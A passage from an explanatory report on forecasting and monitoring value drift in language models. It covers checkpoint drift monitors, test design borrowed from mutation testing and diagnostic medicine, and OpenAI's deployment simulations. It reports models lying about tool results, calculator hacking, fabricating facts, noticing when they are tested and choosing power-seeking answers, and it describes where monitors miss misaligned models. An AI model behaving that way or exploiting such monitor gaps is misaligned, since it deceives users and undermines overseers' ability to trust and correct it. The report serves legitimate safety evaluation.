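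Longer training required a different alarm. In runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers built a replacement that also considers the training step, and added long harmless runs to its calibration data. In long runs on risky financial advice, it caught every dangerous checkpoint, and it wrongly flagged at most 2.8% of any model's checkpoints in the harmless runs. It flags a checkpoint when the estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%. Raising that threshold to 60% would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% would have wrongly flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

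The original monitor never raised an alarm, at any threshold the researchers tried, on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. After recalibration it did raise alarms, but at the 10% threshold it flagged every safe checkpoint. The original monitor probably missed the misaligned models because it measures how far a model has moved since the start of the run, and a model that starts misaligned needn't move far to remain so. If such a model's values don't change, no drift has occurred and a drift predictor is right not to raise an alarm, but the lack of an alarm isn't evidence that the model is safe.

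### The matched control

A predictor can also appear to transfer because it reacts to something that accompanies drift in every dataset, such as heavy fine-tuning. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt in the extreme-sports dataset. They then trained each of the four original models separately on 1,000 reckless stories and on 1,000 safe ones for the same prompts, with three seeds each, for 24 runs in total.

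By the end of training, the models trained on reckless stories gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the others. The safe stories still changed the models' activations considerably. In Llama, they produced 72% as much drift along the seven traits as the reckless stories did, but the monitor's estimated misalignment rate was 21% as high. Across all 24 runs, the random forest missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones.

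This shows that the monitor does not respond only to the subject of the data, the prompts or fine-tuning itself. It probably does not merely detect harmful data either, because the runs on reckless stories included 60 checkpoints that were still below 6%, and the monitor raised an alarm at no more than two of them. The control does not rule out differences in style or length between the two sets of stories, and answer length mattered a great deal in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

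The control also shows that a predictor can rank checkpoints well and still fail to produce a useful alarm. For Mistral, ridge regression ranked every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one (AUROC 1.000), yet it raised an alarm at all 45 safe checkpoints. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.993, but it missed all eight dangerous checkpoints.

### Planted faults in software

Software engineers have long had the same problem in finding out whether a program's tests would catch real faults. They plant small artificial faults, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. A typical mutant replaces a plus sign with a minus sign or deletes a statement.

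Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants (planted faults) with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 262 of the real faults (73%), a test that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the existing tests had missed. Another 32 would have needed new or stronger ways of planting faults. For the remaining 63, they found no suitable kind of mutant. A perfect score on planted faults would therefore have been weak evidence about a sizeable minority of real ones.

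They also found that collections of tests that detected more mutants were more likely to detect real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, showed that much of this correlation came from the size of the collections, because a larger collection catches more faults of every kind. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was held constant. Differences in fine-tuning strength could inflate a drift predictor's score in the same way. Heavier training tends to produce both more internal movement and more misalignment, so a predictor that measured only movement would do well on a mixture of light and heavy runs.

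Planted faults were still useful for improving tests. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test collections that detected the most planted faults with random collections of the same size. For the real faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top collections improved detection by an average of 11% in one set of programs and 46% in the other.

Tests on planted faults can also rank methods in the wrong order. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) evaluated eight methods of ordering tests to find faults sooner. Scores on mutants, which are planted faults, were about 20% too high on average, and the method that did best on mutants did worst on real faults. Removing trivial and redundant mutants made the scores about 3% too low on average, but the same method still did best on mutants and worst on real faults.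 The differences between methods on real faults were not statistically significant, so chance may explain part of the reversal. When Luo and colleagues also took the tests' running time into account, the two rankings agreed moderately well.

The bias depends on how people plant the faults. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults resembled real ones, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms. Just and colleagues had 357 real faults to compare with their planted ones, but drift researchers have very few confirmed natural cases. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that even for ordinary faults in deep-learning systems, an earlier team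 could reproduce only 52% of those in curated collections.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of cases can inflate a test's accuracy. A new blood test for cancer may look excellent if researchers compare patients with advanced tumours to healthy volunteers. In a clinic, doctors would use it on people who are harder to classify, including those with early tumours and those whose symptoms have another cause. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem, now known as spectrum bias, in 1978.

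Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared the studies' diagnostic odds ratios. In the terms used for drift predictors, with m as the miss rate and f as the false-alarm rate, this is

diagnostic odds ratio = [(1 − m) / m] × [(1 − f) / f]

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). For example, a test whose miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 20% has a ratio of 16. If that ratio were inflated threefold to 48, both rates would appear to be about 13%.

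The estimate is less certain for the most extreme comparison. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) found diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

Many tests of drift predictors, like these studies, compare models trained on openly harmful data with models that hardly changed. The matched control shows signs of the same bias. Qwen drifted least, and the monitor missed 4 of its 8 dangerous checkpoints, compared with 2 of 88 for the other three models. All six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just above the threshold. The same monitor would therefore have missed a larger share of dangerous checkpoints in a test that included more cases of mild drift.

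The medical figures can't be used to correct a drift score. If spectrum bias had inflated the trait-space monitor's odds ratio threefold, an unbiased test would still have given error rates of only about 3%. The monitor did much worse than that in its own transfer tests, so a developer needs to directly measure how changing the cases affects the score.

### Designing an induced-drift test

A good test varies how researchers cause drift and how strong it is. Suppose a developer uses four methods: fine-tuning on harmful advice, altering examples in an ordinary preference-training stage, distillation from a drifted model, and reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes. The developer applies each method to four models at three strengths, which gives 48 runs. Each run has a harmless counterpart that matches it as closely as possible in prompts, answer length and amount of training, which brings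 the total to 96.

The strengths should leave some runs just below the event threshold and others just above it. Researchers can vary the strength by changing the share of harmful examples or loopholes, or the number of parameters that LoRA trains. When Nghiem and colleagues raised the LoRA rank, which sets this number, from 4 to 16 to 128, the average misalignment rate on three datasets rose from 7% to 23% to 29%. Runs that receive harmful data but never drift stay in the test as quiet cases.

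The developer then holds out one method at a time, including all its models, strengths and harmless counterparts. They fit the predictor on the other three methods, check that the calibration data contains drift for every model, and fix the alarm threshold before scoring the held-out runs. They change nothing after scoring. To test transfer to new models as well, they can hold out one model in the same way.

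Here are invented results for two predictors, with misses counted by run:

| Held-out method | Runs that drifted | Missed by predictor A | Missed by predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Altered preference data | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Distillation | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| All methods | 32 | 6 (19%) | 8 (25%) |

Predictor A has the better average, but it missed 83% of the drift from reinforcement learning, while B missed at most 33% of the drift from any one method. The developer should report both the average and the worst result for each predictor, because nobody knows which of the four methods natural drift most resembles, if any. Reporting AUROC for each method would also help explain A's failure. A high value for reinforcement learning would suggest that the alarm threshold is the problem, and a low one would suggest that A's signal doesn't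 carry over to that method.

This kind of test is good at rejecting weak predictors. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to reject any predictor whose miss rate was clearly above 30% for at least one method. If the six reinforcement-learning runs are independent, A's five misses in six give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 42%, so the developer should reject it. B passes, but its two misses in six are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 73%, so passing is only weak evidence that B is a good predictor.

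The test can also compare candidate predictors, preferably on the same runs. A predictor that does better than the others on every held-out method is a sensible first choice. A small lead in the average is a much weaker reason to choose one, because the rankings reversed for software tests and for the random forest and ridge regression.

The test can't show what precision to expect in deployment. Suppose B raised a false alarm in 3 of the 64 quiet runs. Then 24 of its 27 alarms (89%) would have been correct, but that share would be so high only because a third of the runs drifted. With the same error rates and drift in 1 run in 100, its precision would be about 14%. Even that figure assumes that B would have the same miss rate on natural drift, and the same false alarm rate in ordinary training, as it had on runs that the developer designed.

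## Checking forecasts against released models

A developer can also test a predictor by forecasting how a new model will behave, releasing the model, and comparing the forecast with how the model actually behaves. The outcome comes from ordinary development, so the test doesn't depend on whether induced drift resembles natural drift. The fullest published test of this kind is OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues had new models reply to users' old conversations.

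### From old conversations to a frozen forecast

In the main test, the researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. These included harmful content, such as harassment, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. To make the forecasts, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had originally had with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 graded the replies. They froze the forecasts, then applied the same graders to about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They also tested the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after those models were in use.

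Freezing the forecasts is essential because a simulation has many adjustable parts, including the choice of conversations and the graders' instructions. Researchers who already knew the real rates could adjust these parts until the forecasts matched, even without meaning to.

A change in these rates is only evidence of value drift. If a new model lies about its tools more often than the last one, it may have become less honest, or OpenAI may have given it more tools to lie about. OpenAI also updates the instructions that accompany a model while people are using it, which could affect the rate. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Developers should therefore check that a rise lasts for several weeks before counting it as a drift event.

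### Scoring one forecast by hand

For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 25.1 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 39.0.

The researchers first smooth each forecast. If K of N simulated replies show a behaviour, the forecast is

p = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

This adjustment, known as Jeffreys smoothing, matters most when a behaviour never appears. If there are no cases in 200,000 replies, the forecast becomes 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero, which would mean that even one real case was impossible.

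They then calculate a loss, the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real outcome is if the forecast is right. With K and N now counting real replies, the loss per reply is

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

For 100,000 replies, the simulation's total loss is 39 × 8.290 + 99,961 × 0.000251, or 348.4. The simplest alternative, a forecast of no change, uses GPT-5.2's rate of 17.9. Its loss is 39 × 8.628 + 99,961 × 0.000179, or 354.4. The simulation's loss is lower by 6.0, so if the replies are independent, the real outcome was about 400 times as likely under the simulation's forecast.

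To compare the two methods overall, the researchers average the difference in loss over all 20 behaviours. They then recompute this average for every possible combination of signs on the 20 differences. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does.

They also report a multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. For hateful content, it is 1.55 for the simulation and 2.18 for the no-change forecast. A twofold error counts the same on this measure whether the behaviour is rare or common, but it adds about 100 times as much to the loss at 200 cases per 100,000 as at 2.

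### How accurate the forecasts were

The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between behaviours. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
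| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was only 4% off, even though the rate more than tripled. But the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall (p = 0.66). It had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The loss gives so much weight to common behaviours that the average depends heavily on a few of them. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have made the no-change forecast's lead much larger.

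The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release across all three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

Williams and colleagues found that the simulation forecast the direction of large changes better than a set of adversarial prompts, which they had chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. Among the kinds of harmful content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these and the adversarial prompts for 7. The two methods differed in only five cases, three on extremism and two on violent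 wrongdoing, so the comparison has fewer independent cases than it appears to.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to users' conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users are the same, any difference from the real rate comes from the simulation's technical set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without set-up errors, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

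### What changed after release

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes. One had made the forecasts from adversarial prompts too weak, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

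| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so the researchers were clearly not adjusting the analysis in its favour. The copying error alone accounts for the change from 0.20 to 0.66, so one common behaviour can easily decide the result. The researchers say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first forecasts, which did not clearly beat either alternative.

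### Why "no change" is hard to beat

When most behaviours stay the same, a forecast of no change can score better than a simulation that detects the changes, because it is almost exactly right for most behaviours while the simulation makes some error on every one. Suppose a model shows 20 behaviours at a rate of 50 per 100,000 replies each, and in the next model one of them triples to 150. A simulation correctly picks up the change but forecasts every rate 50% too high. Per 100,000 replies, its loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by 4.7 for each of the 19 unchanged behaviours and 14.2 for the one that tripled, a total of about 104. The no-change forecast has no excess loss on the 19 and 65 on the one that tripled, so it scores better. If two behaviours had tripled, the simulation would have scored better, with an excess loss of 113 against 130.

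The no-change forecast is useless as a warning, though, because it never raises an alarm and so has a miss rate of 100%. If the developer in this example investigated every behaviour that the simulation predicted would at least double, they would find the one that tripled and raise no false alarms.

Scoring the forecasts as alarms therefore gives a better idea of their value. Williams and colleagues come close to this by reporting results separately for behaviours that changed a lot. On those, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 cases of 11 for GPT-5.4. But a developer reading a forecast doesn't yet know which behaviours will change. It is more useful to ask how often a forecast of a large rise is right. The study published enough data to work this out for nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, counting any forecast rise of at least 1.5 times as an alarm:

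| Method | Alarms | Alarms followed by a rise of at least 1.5 times | Large rises missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6 | 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Adversarial prompts | 7 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |

The simulation's one false alarm was for violent content, which rose by slightly less than 1.5 times. The simulation's record is promising, but two of its five correct alarms were for extremism, which it forecast would rise from about 0.8 to 1.3 cases per 100,000. In a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations, that is the difference between one case and two, so those two alarms may have been correct by luck.

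### Biases and realism

A forecast that is always wrong by the same factor is easy to correct. The simulation's harassment forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000. The real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, or 1.7 to 1.9 times as high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts a rate of about 56 per 100,000 for the next model and warns that such estimates can have significant biases. If the earlier bias persisted, the real rate would be about 100 per 100,000. The same correction would not work for hateful content, because the simulation's forecast was too low for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but too high for GPT-5.2.

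Outside evaluators can run a less accurate version of the method without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average multiplicative error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

A simulation is useful only if the model behaves as it would with real users. The results for ordinary chat were encouraging. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. Simulated coding work is harder to make realistic because the model runs commands and another model has to invent many of the results.

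OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Leaving out tasks where either model showed such awareness did not shrink the gap, which suggests that test awareness doesn't explain it. But Astra may have suspected a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour.

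### Behaviours that nobody thought to count

A developer can forecast a rate only for a behaviour they know to look for, so Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in the real GPT-5.4 conversations. They found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The calculation assumes that the audit finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. The bound is therefore 20 cases in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

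A behaviour just below this bound of about 0.003% would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. The true bound may be higher because the audit probably misses some cases. If it detected only half of them and ten detections were required, the bound would double to about 0.006%.

Tests of a different OpenAI monitor, used on coding agents, suggest that unfamiliar behaviour is harder to recognize. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then had the monitor rescore known serious examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the examples as at least moderately severe, but it gave the higher rating that usually leads to human review to fewer than half of them.

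Some failures may also take more than one reply to develop. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

Very rare failures are beyond the reach of this method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million conversations is

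1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 157 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times.

### Estimating rarer rates

One way to forecast rarer failures is to measure how likely each query is to cause one. A model may give a harmful answer to a query only once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows.

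A query with elicitation probability p has a score of −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the top 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, even though the highest among the original 1,000 was about 0.01%.

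Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, usually measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

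"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" predicts the highest chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, under any of up to 90,000 system prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no prompt had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when users adapt their attacks to the model.

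Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create this version by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's activations, then correct for the change with a technique known as importance sampling. If x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

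estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × [original model's probability of x / unsafe model's probability of x]

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful answers. If each of these is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, each counts as 1/1,000, and the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time.

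In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. Checking only one answer per query can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples. One rephrasing of a question about spreading xenophobia also raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from below one in a million to 19%.

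The method needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes can outweigh real failures in the estimate when the true rate is very low. As with induced drift generally, the failures that the unsafe version tends to produce may also differ from the original model's rare failures. If they do, a small sample will usually miss the original's failures and the estimate will be too low.

A developer could use either method to compare a new model with its predecessor and treat a large rise as a warning of drift. Jones and colleagues' forecast errors are large enough that a tenfold rise might be only weak evidence of drift, unless the errors for the two models are similar and largely cancel out.

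### The goblins

OpenAI's models have had at least one well-documented case of natural drift, which was harmless. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

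The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

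The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to others. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as training data, which can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company then instructed Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

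The way the taste for goblins spread is relevant to more serious drift, though the taste itself is barely a value. Nobody intended the change, which arose in ordinary training when a reward meant for one setting altered behaviour in others. The effects of a reward that slightly favoured flattery or overconfidence could spread in the same way, and would be harder to notice than a taste for goblins.

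### Testing predictors on past cases

Developers can use cases like this as retrospective tests. If they have saved checkpoints, training data and conversations, they can run a predictor on the material from before the change and see whether it would have flagged the change. Williams and colleagues did something similar with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They report that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release, but they describe this as limited evidence because it involves only one fairly common behaviour. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 5%.

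Hindsight makes retrospective tests too easy. A program that counts the word "goblin" in simulated replies would have given an early warning, but nobody had a reason to choose that word in October 2025. A fair test would have to track every word, or at least a list drawn up without knowledge of the case. If a predictor tracked 10,000 words and 1% of them became much more common with each release, it would raise 100 alarms per release, and "goblin" would be just one of them. An audit limited to misaligned behaviour, such as the one for GPT-5.4, might not have reported the goblins.

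The choice of cases also biases the test. People remember the goblin habit because it kept growing, and forget habits that appeared in one release and faded in the next. Testing only on remembered cases invites the prosecutor's fallacy, because a predictor can flag every one of them and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. The developer should run the predictor on every past release and count all the alarms, after fixing its settings and excluding any data from after the date of each forecast. It also helps if the people who choose the settings don't know which changes later mattered.

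An alarm in November 2025 would have come about four months before OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, the company would have had to find the cause before that model's training began. A retrospective test should also, therefore, measure lead time to the start of training and allow for the time an investigation would have taken.
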